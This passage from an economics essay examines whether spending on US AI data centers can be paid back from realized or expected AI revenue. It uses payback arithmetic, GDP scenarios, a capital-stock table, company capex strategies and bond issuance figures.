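The first explanation can have a large effect. In the model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. A low yield could therefore mean that investors expect little from AI, or that they expect large gains for a small group of people. Low rates are strong evidence against a boom that everyone expects and shares in, but weak evidence about what the people paying for data centers expect.

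### Paying back the servers

A simpler method is to add up the spending. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University did this in 2026 for US data centers, starting from a Goldman Sachs estimate of $581 billion of spending that year, about two-thirds of it on computing equipment. If spending grows by 16% a year, companies will have spent $2.88 trillion on equipment from 2025 to 2030. If the equipment lasts six years, they have to recover $480 billion in 2030 just to get their money back.

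Kshirsagar compares the $480 billion with what AI might add to US output in 2030 in three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute. It would be 89% of the gain in the modest scenario, where AI adds 1.6% to GDP; 17% in the substantial scenario, where AI adds 8.3%; and 4% in the extreme scenario, where AI adds 32.4%. He concludes that the companies seem to be betting on the substantial scenario. Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, with its 5% gain, falls between the modest and substantial ones, so two quite different methods give similar answers.

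The $480 billion leaves out running costs and any return to investors. With the 15% return that Wachter and Wachter assume, the yearly payment on the same equipment would be about $760 billion, which is more than the gain in the modest scenario and about 27% of the gain in the substantial one. Kshirsagar doubts that the equipment will last six years. If it lasted four, recovering the money without any return would take about $570 billion a year.

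AI companies could also get their revenue from money now spent on wages, without adding to GDP. The United States spends about $16 trillion a year on labor, so $480 billion is only 3% of it. But Kshirsagar doubts AI companies could collect that much, because AI has mostly taken over single tasks rather than whole jobs, and employers, workers and customers usually share the savings.

### Expected or realized returns?

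Investors who act only on realized returns would own no more AI capital than current AI earnings can pay for. The table shows estimates of those earnings for each year, based on Wachter and Wachter's starting stock, capex and depreciation, and the annual cost of 40 cents per dollar of capital.

| End of year | Capex that year ($ billions) | AI capital ($ billions) | Extra yearly earnings needed since 2023 ($ billions) |
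|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 691 | 28 |
| 2025 | 381 | 899 | 112 |
| 2026 | 755 | 1,429 | 324 |
| 2027 | 1,090 | 2,162 | 617 |

Spending up to 2025 was not far ahead of realized returns. Synergy estimated that generative AI was adding about $200 billion a year to the large internet companies' revenue by mid-2025. If a little over half of that was left after running costs, it would have covered the $112 billion.

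Under the 2027 plans, however, companies would need about $1.2 trillion of extra revenue a year to earn $617 billion, if half of AI revenue were left after running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The internet companies earn more than that from AI, but probably not ten times more. So the 2027 plans make sense only for investors who act on expected returns.

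However, the timing of the spending suggests that managers' expectations depend on results. If companies had known from the start that AI was 2.7 times more productive, they would have spent about $1.2 trillion in 2024 and about $420 billion a year after that, according to Wachter and Wachter's equation. Instead, their spending rose every year. Wachter and Wachter point out that ordinary adjustment costs can't explain this, because spending would still be highest at the start. Chip shortages probably explain some of it. Managers may also have raised their forecasts as revenue came in. Spending through 2025 implies a boom of only 1.4-fold, and spending through 2026 implies 2.0-fold.

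Investors who based their spending more strictly on realized returns would keep it close to a fixed multiple of AI earnings, avoid long commitments, and buy equipment that pays off quickly. Microsoft comes closest to this approach. About 75% of its latest quarterly capex went to short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Alphabet is furthest from it, with more than $1 trillion of commitments.

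A year of disappointing AI revenue would make it easier to tell the two kinds of investor apart. Those who follow realized returns would cut their orders within a few months, while those who act on expected returns would keep building as long as they still thought the revenue would come. By then, though, the decision may also depend on lenders, and a company that still expected high returns would have to cut its spending if its lenders wanted to see the returns first. The five largest spenders issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports, and Bank of America forecasts that their capex will exceed their cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027.
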